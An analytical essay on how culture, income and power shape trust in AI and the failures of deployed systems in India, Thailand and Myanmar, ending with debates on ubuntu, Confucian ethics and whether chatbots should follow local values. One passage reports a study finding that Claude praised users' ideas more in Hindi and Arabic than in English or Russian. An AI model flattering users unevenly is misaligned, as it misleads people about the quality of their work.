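Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, one of the largest recent surveys, conducted by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They defined trust as a willingness to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it. By this measure, 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. In emerging economies, 84% of people accepted AI at least moderately, compared with 65% in advanced ones.

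The table combines some of these results with the 2025 individualism index by Akaliyski and colleagues. Regular use means using AI tools on purpose at least every few months.

| Country | Economy | Individualism index | Trust AI | Use AI regularly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | Emerging | 39 | 76% | 92% |
| China | Emerging | 49 | 68% | 89% |
| South Africa | Emerging | 48 | 62% | 83% |
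| Turkey | Emerging | 37 | 56% | 81% |
| Argentina | Emerging | 56 | 46% | 75% |
| South Korea | Advanced | 48 | 44% | 61% |
| United Kingdom | Advanced | 69 | 42% | 52% |
| United States | Advanced | 62 | 41% | 53% |
| Italy | Advanced | 56 | 40% | 60% |
| Australia | Advanced | 68 | 36% | 50% |
| Japan | Advanced | 60 | 28% | 50% |

Across these 11 countries, trust tends to be higher where individualism is lower (a correlation of about −.75), which fits the claim about collectivist societies. But the type of economy separates the countries even better, since every emerging economy in the table has higher trust than any advanced one. Within the two groups, the correlation with individualism shrinks to about −.52 and −.25, and neither figure is reliable with only five or six countries in each group.

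Other countries in the survey fit the claim poorly. Norway is in one of the world's most individualist regions, and 54% of Norwegians trusted AI. In nearby Finland, only 25% did, the lowest share among the 47 countries surveyed.

### Why two countries are not enough

Suppose a researcher wants to explain why trust is 27 points higher in China than in the United States. The explanation might look like this:

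Gap in trust = a × gap in individualism + b × gap in income + c × gap in AI use + …

The researcher knows the gaps but not a, b or c, which represent how much each factor matters. Two countries give only one such equation, and any combination that adds up to 27 fits it. Surveying a million people in each country would measure the gaps more precisely but would not help the researcher choose between the explanations.

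Japan's figures count against the idea that individualism alone caused the gap in trust between China and the United States. If it did, each point lower on the individualism index would raise trust by about two points (27 ÷ 13). Japan scores two points below the United States for individualism, so trust should be about four points higher there, but it is 13 points lower. Hofstede's original scores would make the prediction worse, because they put Japan 45 points below the United States.

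The rival explanations also have problems. Higher incomes might reduce trust because AI is less useful to people who already have good services. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI can fill gaps in poorer countries, such as a shortage of doctors. In emerging economies, 82% of people said they had experienced or seen benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced ones. But income cannot explain why Norwegians trust AI much more than Finns do.

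Economic growth could matter separately, since people who have seen new technology arrive together with rising incomes may expect the same from AI. This would fit India, China and Japan but does not fit South Africa, where growth has been weak for years yet 62% of people trust AI.

Age is a less promising explanation. Emerging economies have younger populations, and younger people trust AI more, but Gillespie and colleagues report that the differences between the two types of economy remained after they controlled for age and education. But these controls cannot fully correct for who answers an online survey. About half of respondents had a university education, and an online sample in a country such as Nigeria misses many poorer and rural people.

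In the table, regular use of AI and trust in it are closely correlated, at about .94. However, people may use AI because they trust it, and trust has fallen as use has spread. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% in two years, while the share who were worried rose from 49% to 62%. In Japan, the share willing to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21%. A country's individualism hardly changes in two years, so other factors must be able to change trust substantially.

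In a statistical model by Gillespie and colleagues, the strongest influence on trust in AI was whether people thought that laws and safeguards were adequate and that organisations would develop and use AI in the public interest. Someone who trusts companies to use AI well almost has to trust AI to some extent, so part of this result is circular. Political systems may also affect the answers. China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are among the six most trusting countries, and people there may hear less criticism of technology that their governments promote, or be more careful about criticising it themselves.

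Finally, people in some countries may be more inclined to agree with whatever a survey says. This may exaggerate the difference in enthusiasm, but it does not explain why people in emerging economies reported less worry (56% against 64%) along with more optimism (82% against 61%) and more excitement (74% against 51%). If a habit of agreeing were the main cause, they should have reported more worry too.

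### Studies that compare many countries

With data from enough countries, researchers can start to separate these explanations, but this remains difficult because the same countries tend to be rich, secular and individualist and to have older populations. Researchers can instead compare people within each country, where national wealth and growth are the same for everyone.

*Difference in and influences on public opinion about artificial intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) examined age, education, religiousness, trust in institutions and use of science news as possible influences on opinion in 20 economies. According to a summary in *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), most of these factors had small effects on individuals' opinions, and opinions still differed between economies. *Conditional Values* also cites a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which found that national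 culture changes how strongly other factors predict people's attitudes to adopting AI. If so, culture may matter mainly by changing the effects of other factors.

Flanders and Nungsari analysed the newest wave of the World Values Survey, with 40,960 people in 24 countries. The survey asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity, a broader question than whether someone would use or trust it. Among those who gave one of these answers, 57% said it was good. The study includes values closely related to individualism, such as support for personal choice about sex, marriage and family, but it does not use an individualism scale.

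Flanders and Nungsari trained a model to predict opinions of AI from 287 survey questions and similar information. The best predictor was whether people thought that science and technology make the world better. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the question about science and technology, its success rate fell to 75%. The link between liking technology in general and liking AI is unsurprising, and it doesn't explain why some people are more optimistic than others.

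Flanders and Nungsari then grouped the countries by their people's values, without using their opinions of AI:

| Group | Examples | Had an opinion of AI | Said AI is good, among those with an opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religious and traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Mixed | Colombia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan | 87.0% | 57.3% |
| Secular and liberal | Canada, Japan, Sweden, United States | 94.2% | 61.0% |

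The most traditional group was the most favourable to AI, as the claim about collectivist societies predicts. But the mixed group, whose values are also much more traditional than Sweden's or Canada's, was the least favourable. This ranking leaves out people who said they had never heard of AI. Including them, roughly 54% of people in the first group, 50% in the second and 57% in the third said that AI was good, which puts the secular and liberal countries first.

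This problem affects any comparison between countries with different levels of awareness. People in Indonesia or Egypt who have heard of AI are probably not typical of their country. The survey also seems to have handled the question differently in different countries. It recorded nobody in Morocco or Singapore who had never heard of AI, which may be due to translation or how interviewers recorded answers.

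Values explained very little of the variation in individuals' opinions of AI. When Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into 11 groups with similar values and social positions, the share who thought AI was good ranged from 49.1% to 62.2%. The highest figure came from a group of secular people with liberal views on private life, whom they call individualists. Three religious groups were close behind, all at about 60%, while another religious group had the lowest figure. Group membership accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in opinions, and a typical group's average was about four percentage points from the overall figure.

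Comparisons within countries do not support the claim either. In the mixed group of countries, people who were more liberal about personal choice were more likely to think AI was good, after adjustment for education, resources, trust in institutions and other values. In the secular and liberal countries, such views made almost no difference. The result for the mixed countries was less stable than the one for optimism about science, but it illustrates the ecological fallacy. Even if collectivist countries were more favourable to AI on average, the less traditional people in them could still favour it most.

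The reasons for people's opinions also seem to vary between countries. When Flanders and Nungsari trained their model on 23 countries and tested it on the remaining one, its average success rate fell to about 65%. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco it was below 55%, and the lowest figure, 48%, was slightly worse than guessing.

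## Field studies of deployed systems

Whether a system works in practice depends on phones, clinics, call centres and internet connections as well as on what its users want. Researchers study deployed systems by interviewing people, watching them at work, or analysing records of what the systems did. These case studies can show that a harm occurred and how, but not how common it is, because researchers tend to go where they expect trouble and tools that work without incident rarely become case studies.

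Field studies also help separate explanations that surveys do not distinguish. A system may fail abroad because its users hold different values, but also because it lacks data in their language, the infrastructure is poor, the law is different, or the people it harms have little power to object.

### Fairness testing in India

Developers often test a system for unfairness by dividing people into groups and comparing how it treats them. One common standard, equal opportunity, requires a lender to give people who would repay a loan the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. To run the test, developers have to know which groups matter, who belongs to each, and what each person did. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, give reasons to doubt that developers can know any of these things in India.

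The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 36 experts, including 11 computer scientists, nine activists and six specialists in law and public policy. All had spent 10 to 30 years working with marginalised communities or on social justice, and 24 lived in India. The researchers also analysed news reports, policy documents and earlier research on Indian AI systems. Much of the evidence is therefore second-hand. People who work on injustice will know of more failures than most, but they are also well placed to explain how those failures happen.

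An Indian audit would need to cover caste and religion as well as gender, and the usual ways of inferring a person's group work poorly in India. American researchers can often use postcode as a proxy for race because of past segregation, but in India slums and expensive houses may share a postcode. Skin tone is only weakly related to caste. Surnames are a better indicator, but there is no large public dataset of Indian names for testing. A developer who copied an American audit could confirm that a model treats men and women equally but miss that it rejects Dalits.

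The assumption that each account belongs to one person also fails. Many apps identify people by phone number, but Indian women often borrow phones, and many people use several SIM cards or change numbers frequently. When data collectors go door to door, the male head of a household may answer for the women, and the collectors record his answers as the women's. One interviewee's research found that women took out and repaid loans in male relatives' names because they expected the credit-scoring system to be biased against women.

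A made-up example shows how this distorts the data. Suppose a lender has 100 loans in men's names. Men actually took 60 of them and repaid 80%, while their wives took the other 40 and repaid 95%. The lender sees 86 of 100 loans repaid and concludes that men repay 86% of the time, which is six points too high because the women's repayments are credited to the men. An audit of the lender's data could not detect this, because the audit relies on the same faulty records.

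Other people are missing from the data altogether. About half of India's population, mainly women, rural people and Adivasis (the country's indigenous peoples), had no internet access at the time. Several interviewees worried about apps that let people report unsafe places, because middle-class users supplied most of the reports and tended to mark slums and Dalit and Muslim areas as dangerous. Police who use the resulting safety scores may patrol those areas more heavily.

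India's constitution allows quotas, known as reservations, for Dalits, Adivasis and other groups, and nearly all the interviewees suggested them as a model for fair algorithms. The American legal tradition behind standards such as equal opportunity is much more hostile to quotas. A model can meet the equal opportunity standard by giving equally qualified applicants from every caste the same chance, and still admit fewer Dalits than an Indian quota requires.

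Sambasivan and colleagues mention individualism and collectivism only when reviewing earlier research on how societies think about justice. Their own findings concern inequality within India. Interviewees described Indian AI engineers as mostly men from privileged castes and classes, far removed from the people their systems affect. In cities such as Panchkula and Nagpur, employers gave Dalit sanitation workers trackers with cameras, microphones and GPS, and some women avoided using the toilet for fear of being filmed. A country's individualism score cannot describe this conflict, because the employers and the workers come from the same country.

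Popular lending apps treated daily calls to one's parents as a sign of good credit, along with having more than 58 contacts and playing car-racing games. Counting these calls rewards close family ties, which runs against the idea of individualist technology, but it only benefits people who have their own phone.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if doctors do not catch the damage early. Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year but had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, and results could take ten weeks. Google's AI system could, in principle, read an image in under ten minutes.

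For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system to screen for diabetic retinopathy at 11 Thai clinics. The visits took place over eight months, according to Beede's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020). The system rejected images that were too dark or blurred, since a poor image can hide signs of disease. But nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and more than a fifth of their images were rejected. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* puts the rejection rate at 8% to 39%.

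The study's original rules required nurses to refer patients with ungradable images to a specialist elsewhere. For some patients, this meant a long journey and a day's lost pay, often when the nurse thought their eyes were healthy. The system also had to upload each image over the internet. At one clinic with a slow connection, staff screened only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

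A parallel study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on 7,651 Thai patients and found it 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. This accuracy is compatible with the nurses' complaints, because accuracy is only part of what a clinic needs. A system that is right about 95% of the images it grades would give a correct answer on the spot for 87% of all images if it rejected 8% of them, but for only 58% if it rejected 39%.

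The main problem was that the system needed better images than the clinics could reliably produce. Rejecting doubtful images is a precaution, but it burdens patients much more when the specialist is in another town than when one works in the same building. The researchers eased the problem without changing the algorithm, by having specialists review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. There is little sign of a clash of values. A badly lit clinic with slow internet could have the same trouble in any country, and Beede told MIT Technology Review that patients "didn't really care" whether a person or an AI read their images, and cared more about what the visit would be like.

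Google continued the project after these failures. It and its partner Perceptra plan to screen about a million people in Thailand over ten years, according to The Nation Thailand's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025). It is hard to tell how common such problems are in other clinics. Researchers have published little about how such algorithms perform in everyday use, as Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, a study of Google's system after an Indian eye hospital introduced it.

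### Predictive policing in Delhi

Police in Delhi map reported crimes to find "hotspots", and the maps are a basis for CMAPS, a system for predicting crime. Vidushi Marda, of the rights organisation ARTICLE 19, and the sociologist Shivangi Narayan studied the mapping from inside the police and published their findings in 2020. They had hoped to examine datasets and models, but Marda explains in Analytics India Magazine's *In Conversation With Vidushi Marda, Senior Programme Officer at ARTICLE-19* that they soon decided to start with how the police create the data. Their evidence therefore covers what goes into the maps, not how accurate the predictions are.

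Much of the data comes from calls to the police emergency number. The staff who answer decide what kind of crime each call describes and whether the call is legitimate. In The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*, Narayan recounts that some of them told her people in "posh areas" do not call, while poor people are always fighting and asking the police to intervene. Marda adds that the staff took calls from poorer people less seriously, and that a woman's clothing could affect whether they believed her. The location database was also poor, especially for temporary settlements without standard addresses.

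Some of these distortions make poor areas look more dangerous relative to rich ones, and others make them look safer. Suppose a slum and a rich area each have 100 crimes. Slum residents report 80 of theirs, while rich residents report 30 and handle the rest privately. If call takers dismiss 40% of the slum's calls and 10% of the rich area's, the map shows 48 crimes in the slum and 27 in the rich area. If they instead dismiss 70% of the slum's calls, the map shows only 24 crimes there, and the slum looks safer than the rich area. Prejudice could therefore lead the police to watch poor people too closely or to ignore crimes against them. Fieldwork can reveal both mechanisms, but measuring their overall effect would require an independent count of crimes, such as a survey of victims.

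Better data might not have helped much, since at least one officer explained away data that contradicted his belief. He told Narayan that "Muslim areas" were responsible for crime in the city. When she pointed out that his own maps showed hardly any crime there, he replied that the residents went out to steal in richer areas.

British colonial law classed whole tribes as criminal by birth, and an essay from the AI Now Institute argues that Indian police records still label people as habitual offenders based on colonial ideas about caste. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *The use of facial recognition technology for policing in Delhi* argues that the uneven distribution of police stations and cameras is also likely to expose some groups to more surveillance than others.

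Ge and colleagues attribute the Delhi system's failures to the implicit culture of the police as an institution, whereas Prabhakaran and colleagues had national and regional cultures in mind when they defined cultural incongruency. The Delhi system fitted police culture too well instead of clashing with it, and the people who suffered were outside that culture.

### Hate speech in Myanmar

Facebook's failure to remove hate speech in Myanmar is one of the best-known cases in which language was central. In the 2010s, the site was many people's main source of news, and some users spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. A military campaign began driving hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country in August 2017. A year later, Reuters found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Rohingya and other Muslims still on the site. Facebook had only two Burmese-speaking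 reviewers in early 2015, when it already had millions of users in Myanmar.

Facebook's automatic translation tool turned a Burmese call to kill Muslims into an English sentence about not having a rainbow. Many people in Myanmar also typed with a font called Zawgyi, which stores Burmese letters differently from Unicode, the international standard. Two posts could look identical on screen but be stored as different strings of characters, which made it harder for Facebook to detect hate speech automatically. In November 2018, Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

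Prabhakaran and colleagues would call Facebook's failure in Myanmar a safety gap. Facebook's own rules already banned calls for violence, so this was not a dispute over values. The company had expanded into Myanmar before it could enforce those rules in Burmese. In the earlier "shaheed" example, platforms made the opposite mistake and removed harmless posts because they misunderstood a word. The Myanmar posts show that moderation failed, but not how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook.

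### Comparing the causes

The table rates how much each cause contributed. The researchers did not rank the causes, so the ratings are judgments based on the evidence above. "Different values" means a conflict between the values built into a system and those of the people it affected.

| Case | Different values | Missing language data | Poor infrastructure | Law | Unequal power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
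| Credit scoring in India | Possible | Little sign | Contributed | Contributed | Main cause |
| Worker trackers in India | Little sign | Little sign | Little sign | Contributed | Main cause |
| Eye screening in Thailand | Little sign | Little sign | Main cause | Little sign | Contributed |
| Crime mapping in Delhi | Little sign | Little sign | Contributed | Contributed | Main cause |
| Facebook in Myanmar | Little sign | Main cause | Contributed | Little sign | Contributed |

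The legal factor for credit scoring and the worker trackers is weak regulation, which interviewees blamed for the poor treatment of Indian users in general. In Delhi, the legal factor is the legacy of colonial classifications. Unequal power contributed in Thailand, where the patients who suffered most could not easily travel or miss work, and in Myanmar, where the targets were a persecuted minority with little influence over a foreign company.

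Only the problem with credit scoring might be due to individualism. Sambasivan and colleagues trace it to men's better access to phones, documents and travel. A woman may borrow her husband's phone because she has none, not because she prefers to share. But an app that treats each phone as one person's property also makes an individualist assumption, and one could argue that it fails in India because families there share more of their lives. Changes in sharing as phones get cheaper could help show which explanation is right. If women get their own phones and stop sharing, poverty and inequality were probably the main causes. If families who can afford several phones still share accounts, values are a better explanation.

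These cases are not a representative sample, and they may understate the role of values. Staff notice at once when a system rejects an image, but nothing alerts anyone when a chatbot's advice steers someone slightly away from their family. Most people who follow a chatbot's advice about their family leave no public record of it.

### What conversation logs add

Logs of real conversations can reveal patterns that never become news. Huang and colleagues began *Values in the Wild* with 700,000 conversations people had with Claude in one week of February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgment than on facts. A Claude model then listed the values each reply expressed.

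The most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). These are qualities of a good office assistant and have no clear place on a scale from individualism to collectivism. Three-quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than about 125 conversations. Filial piety, the duty to respect and care for one's parents, was among the less common values.

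In relationship advice, "healthy boundaries" appeared more often than it would if values and topics were unrelated. This alone does not establish individualism, because a value can exceed that baseline and still be rare. Suppose 1% of all replies mention boundaries, so that one would expect 150 mentions in 15,000 conversations about relationships. If 600 of those conversations mentioned them, the link would be very strong, yet 96% of the relationship advice would not mention boundaries. Setting a boundary can also mean different things, such as refusing to see a violent former partner or ignoring a mother's views on marriage.

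The study did not compare countries. It also recorded users' values only when they stated them, which they did in fewer than half of the conversations, although it inferred Claude's unstated values from its choices. If a user took a duty to their parents for granted and Claude advised them to put themselves first, the analysis could miss the conflict.

Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, compared 309,815 conversations with three newer models in 20 languages. The researchers grouped values that tended to appear together and found four main scales, including warmth versus rigor and deference versus caution. They then compared languages, controlling for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour and more praise for people's ideas, and most rigorous in English and Russian,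 with more corrections and requests for evidence. Two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could therefore get different impressions of how good it is.

None of the four scales measures individualism versus collectivism. The warmth in Hindi and Arabic is not necessarily a sign of collectivism, even though speakers of both languages live mainly in regions that score as collectivist. As Geert Hofstede pointed out, collectivism does not mean warmth. A chatbot can, for example, warmly encourage someone to defy their parents. The four scales also capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, so they could miss a difference in individualism.

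Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. Claude may have had less training in some languages, or the training text may contain more professional writing in some languages than in others. Claude may also be adapting to how people normally talk in each language, which users might welcome. Part of the difference could also come from the measurement, because the Claude model that did the labelling counted polite language as a sign of warmth. If Hindi requires polite forms where English does not, replies in Hindi could score as warmer without being any more encouraging.

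## Whether AI systems should follow local values

Even a perfect measurement of a country's values would not settle whether an AI system should follow, ignore or question them. Some researchers favour adjusting systems to each country's measured values. Others object that this reduces a people to a stereotype, or look for a better starting point in moral traditions such as ubuntu and Confucianism.

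### Designing by cultural dimensions

The case for building country scores such as Hofstede's into AI systems runs roughly like this:

1. Every system that gives advice has default values, whether or not its developers chose them.
2. Defaults that nobody chose tend to come from the societies that supplied most of the data and developers.
3. Country scores offer an explicit alternative, which outsiders can check and compare.
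4. An explicit standard is better than an unexamined default.
5. Therefore, developers should design systems around country scores.

Critics of the approach accept part of this. *Against 'softmaxing' culture* (Mwesigwa, 2025) grants that Hofstede's dimensions and the World Values Survey have produced useful insights into AI models. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) calls databases of survey values practical and scalable.

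The fourth premise is the weakest, because a standard can be explicit and still be wrong for many of the people it covers. A rule that chatbots should urge Kenyans to defer to their families would be easy to inspect and compare with the rule for Swedes, but it would fail every Kenyan who wanted help standing up to their family.

Mwesigwa raises the charge of essentialism, arguing that any attempt to define a culture in a dataset risks stereotyping its members, because culture is dynamic and exists in relationships. *Postcolonial Computing*, a 2010 paper by Lilly Irani and colleagues that Mwesigwa quotes, similarly argues that people's relationships with technology "become meaningful contingently and dynamically as social activity unfolds". *Avoiding Culturalism in Technological Development* (Murphy and Largacha-Martínez, 2023) uses "culturalism" to mean the mistake of treating culture as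 an objective, prepackaged thing that explains what people do. A postcolonial critic can add that outsiders often choose the categories, as British officials did when they labelled some Indian tribes "criminal".

Essentialism can also be flattering. One example, from Communications of the ACM, is Japan, which writers often portray as a country where people form emotional bonds with robots. People form such bonds in many countries, so a designer who treated them as a Japanese trait would misunderstand people in Japan and elsewhere.

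Mwesigwa's term "softmaxing" is a metaphor for the way models favour common expressions and suppress rare ones. It comes from softmax, the formula that turns a language model's scores for possible next words into probabilities. The formula can also reproduce rare expressions as often as people use them. If people in a region use three greetings 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, a model that had learned these frequencies exactly would still produce the rarest greeting 10% of the time. If its developer halved the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, the shares would become about 91%, 7% and 2%. Models do flatten language, but this depends partly on choices that developers can change.

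Mwesigwa wants researchers to start by asking "When is culture?" instead of "What is culture?", meaning when and in what relationships a cultural value becomes relevant. For example, a user's religion might matter a great deal when she plans a funeral and not at all when she fixes a spreadsheet. Mwesigwa's short position paper does not describe an evaluation built on this question, so it is hard to say whether one would work better.

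The best reply to the critics is that developers can use an average without believing that everyone shares it. They can treat a country's score as a first guess and drop it when the user says something more specific. They also need a method that works in 100 countries, and studying each community closely is slow. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Taming Cultural Fractals*, accept that some distortion is inevitable, as it is when a mapmaker flattens the globe. They recommend narrower targets, such as Vietnamese family dynamics, which would reduce the simplification but not eliminate it. Vietnamese families also differ from one another, and the paper itself compares culture to a fractal, which has new detail at every scale.

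Guessing a user's values from their nationality is more worthwhile when the system cannot easily learn more. A chatbot can ask, and one answer about the user's family will usually be more informative than their nationality. Country scores are therefore more useful for checking whether a system favours the same few societies everywhere than for deciding what to tell one person. This fits Hofstede's rule that his survey should not be used to compare individuals.

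The critics' argument also has a limit, because if cultures had nothing in common, outsiders could not understand one at all and asking them to try would be pointless. Mwesigwa accepts the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu's argument that communication between cultures requires some universals. Wiredu's examples include the ability to learn from experience and a due concern for other people.

### Ubuntu

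Ubuntu is a southern African idea about what makes someone a person, often summarised as "a person is a person through others". The best-known attempt to apply it to AI is a 2020 paper by Sabelo Mhlambi, then a fellow at Harvard. Mhlambi, in *From Rationality to Relationality*, argues that AI developed from a Western view that rationality is what makes someone a person. People in power used that view to deny full personhood to others because of their race or sex, and Mhlambi is not surprised that AI reproduces similar exclusions. The argument has roughly this form:

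1. People become persons through their relationships with others.
2. Treating people as isolated sets of data damages those relationships.
3. Systems that monitor people to predict and influence their behaviour treat them this way.
4. Therefore, such systems violate people's personhood.

Wright (2020) explains in *Research summary* that, for Mhlambi, people achieve personhood by serving their community, and can lose and regain it. Personhood depends on social progress, social harmony and human dignity. In this account, predictive policing, for example, takes away dignity by treating a person as data points separate from their community. If the argument is right, more accurate predictions would not remove the wrong.

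Ubuntu can also change the analysis of consent. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) finds that writers on AI often praise ubuntu without letting it affect their conclusions, but identifies privacy as an exception. The usual model treats data as belonging to one person, who can agree to share it. Suppose a woman pastes her family's group chat into a chatbot. She has consented, but her relatives, whose words and secrets are in the chat, have not. A relational view also considers the relatives' interests.

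*Beyond the Algorithm* considers a medical AI system that correctly identifies a patient's risk and recommends a proven treatment, but ignores the patient's family obligations and ability to follow the treatment. Someone taking an ubuntu view would also ask whether the recommendation supports the relationships that care depends on.

Ubuntu is a view about how people ought to treat one another, whereas a country's collectivism score describes how its people answer a survey on average. A country where most people were fiercely loyal to their relatives and cruel to strangers might score as highly collectivist, yet the cruelty would violate ubuntu. Some writers nevertheless equate ubuntu with collectivism. Accel AI's *Introduction to Ubuntu Collectivism Theory Applied to AI Ethics* (2022) uses the word "collectivism" in its title, and Boston University's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save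 Us from AI Bias?* describes ubuntu as putting the community's good before individual self-interest.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises one version, in which people should identify with others, care about their quality of life and never divide the world into "us" and "them". They should also give priority to people they already have ties with. This priority resembles in-group loyalty, but the other rules limit it.

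Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, raises several objections to using ubuntu to guide AI. The most practical is that ubuntu is too vague, since it is unclear how a developer should change a system to reflect the idea that "a person is a person through others". Yilma also doubts that ubuntu represents Africa. The saying became popular only in the early 1990s, and although South Africa's interim constitution mentioned ubuntu, the drafters of the current one left it out. Of the five national AI strategies Yilma examined, only Benin's reflects similar values, and it never uses the word "ubuntu".

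The evidence from the strategies is weaker than it looks. Four of the five came from Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, and none came from mainland southern Africa, where ubuntu has its roots. The strategies can cast doubt on the claim that ubuntu is pan-African, but they are little evidence of how important it is in Zimbabwe or South Africa. Governments may also have left ubuntu out because they copied foreign models. Mauritius mainly used the policies of wealthy Western countries as a benchmark, which is the kind of dependence that supporters of ubuntu criticize. An ethical argument for ubuntu can also be sound even if no government has adopted it.

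Another dispute is over whether ubuntu can protect individual liberty. In 2011 the philosopher Thaddeus Metz tried to turn it into a fairly precise principle that would do so and could serve as a foundation for human rights. Anthony Oyowe replied that the attempt ultimately fails. An AI system that followed a version of ubuntu without secure individual rights could side with a family against one of its members. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* adds that treating ubuntu as Africa's only contribution to ethics ignores the continent's many other thinkers. Replacing a stereotype of the collectivist African with one of the ubuntu African would still be essentialist.

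### Confucian roles and harmony

Confucian thinkers also hold that people become persons through relationships, but they put more weight on the family and on social roles. *Dao, Harmony and Personhood* (Wong, 2011) explains that each role, such as parent, friend or ruler, comes with responsibilities that people have to learn and practise. Those who fail badly enough stop being persons in the full sense. The powerful have duties too, so a parent who gives a child no love or guidance has failed as a parent, even if the child is obedient.

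The ideal relationship is harmonious, but harmony does not require everyone to agree. Confucius said that a gentleman harmonises without merely agreeing, while a petty person agrees without harmonising. Confucian texts compare harmony to cooking and music, where different elements support one another and none overpowers the rest. A quiet family is not harmonious if one member silently gives up everything.

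Wong calls it a serious distortion to say that Confucianism puts the collective above the self, because Confucianism does not draw a sharp line between the two. A Confucian might therefore reject a survey question that makes people choose between the individual and the group.

A story about Confucius also counts against basing advice on nationality. Two students, Zilu and Ranyou, each asked whether to act at once on what they had learned. Confucius told Zilu to wait, since his father and elder brothers were still alive, and told Ranyou to go ahead. When a third student asked why, Confucius explained that Ranyou was timid and needed encouragement, while Zilu had too much energy and needed restraint. The students shared a culture and asked the same question, but good advice for one would have been bad for the other. A chatbot that gave every Chinese user the same "Confucian" answer would ignore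 such differences between individuals.

Wong judges a device by whether it helps people to fulfil their roles. He mentions a robot that lets a distant grandparent take part in a grandchild's life. The same test could count against a chatbot that is always available and patient if people used it to avoid talking to their families.

The main objection is that someone has to decide what each role requires. The five basic Confucian relationships include husband and wife, and ruler and minister, and for centuries people used such roles to justify obedience. *AI for Social Good, AI for Datong* (Wong, 2021) describes the Chinese government and technology companies as active promoters of AI's role in people's lives. If such organisations defined harmony, it could easily come to mean not complaining. A Confucian can reply that this is mere agreement, which Confucius criticised. That reply works in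 a philosophical debate, but developers would still need to say who may challenge their definition of a good daughter or citizen. Wong admits that his proposal may seem vague, but argues that ethics is a skill people practise, with no final list of answers.

### From what most people believe to what a system should advise

In one of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, a husband expects his new wife to give up her career. Suppose his family agrees with him, she asks a chatbot what to do, and reliable surveys show that most people in her country would side with the family. One could argue:

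1. Most people in her country believe she should give up her career.
2. AI systems should give people the advice that most people in their country would give.
3. Therefore, the chatbot should advise her to give up her career.

A survey can support the first premise. It cannot support the second, which is a moral claim about how systems should behave.

Someone might defend the second premise by saying that local people know best what works locally. They may know, for example, that relatives will refuse to help with her children if she keeps working, which is a good reason to warn her about that risk. But the survey's respondents have never met her and do not know how much she values her work, whether she could return to it later, or how her husband treats her.

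Another defence is based on self-determination, and holds that a company in California has no business overruling another country's values. This is a serious objection to a company that tries to change those values. But a community's right to make its own rules does not obviously include a right to make each member's career decisions. And if a chatbot urged her to resign, a foreign company's product would still be taking sides in her marriage.

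The average may not describe people like her. For example, if 70% of men and 50% of women side with the family, and there are equal numbers of each, the national figure is 60%, although women are evenly divided. If only 30% of women with jobs agree, most women in her position reject the advice that the average supports. Those women belong to the culture as much as her husband's parents do, so "local values" include the values of people who disagree with the majority.

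Powerful people can also exploit appeals to culture. Wong's *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) describes how people can justify ignoring an ethical demand by claiming that the local culture either lacks a value, such as privacy, or holds a conflicting one, such as approval of state intervention. Either claim could be true of a society on average and still be a poor reason to watch or silence someone who objects.

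### Four ways to answer her

A developer could have the chatbot match the national average, affirm her autonomy, set out both views or ask what she wants. The results depend on what she wants already:

| Policy | She wants to keep her job | She is undecided | She wants to stop working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match the average | Argues against her | Steers her towards stopping | Supports her |
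| Affirm her autonomy | Supports her | Tells her the choice is hers | Supports her, or urges her to stay independent |
| Set out both views | May repeat what she knows | Helps her compare | May repeat what she knows |
| Ask what she wants | Helps her act on her decision | Helps if the questions are good | Helps her act on her decision |

A chatbot that matches a society's average values serves a user well only if she already shares them. If she does not, it adds to the pressure on her to conform.

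Affirming her autonomy could mean supporting whatever she decides, or encouraging her to have her own income and be self-reliant. The two conflict if she wants to leave work. If a chatbot cited her autonomy as a reason not to leave, it would be promoting a particular way of life.

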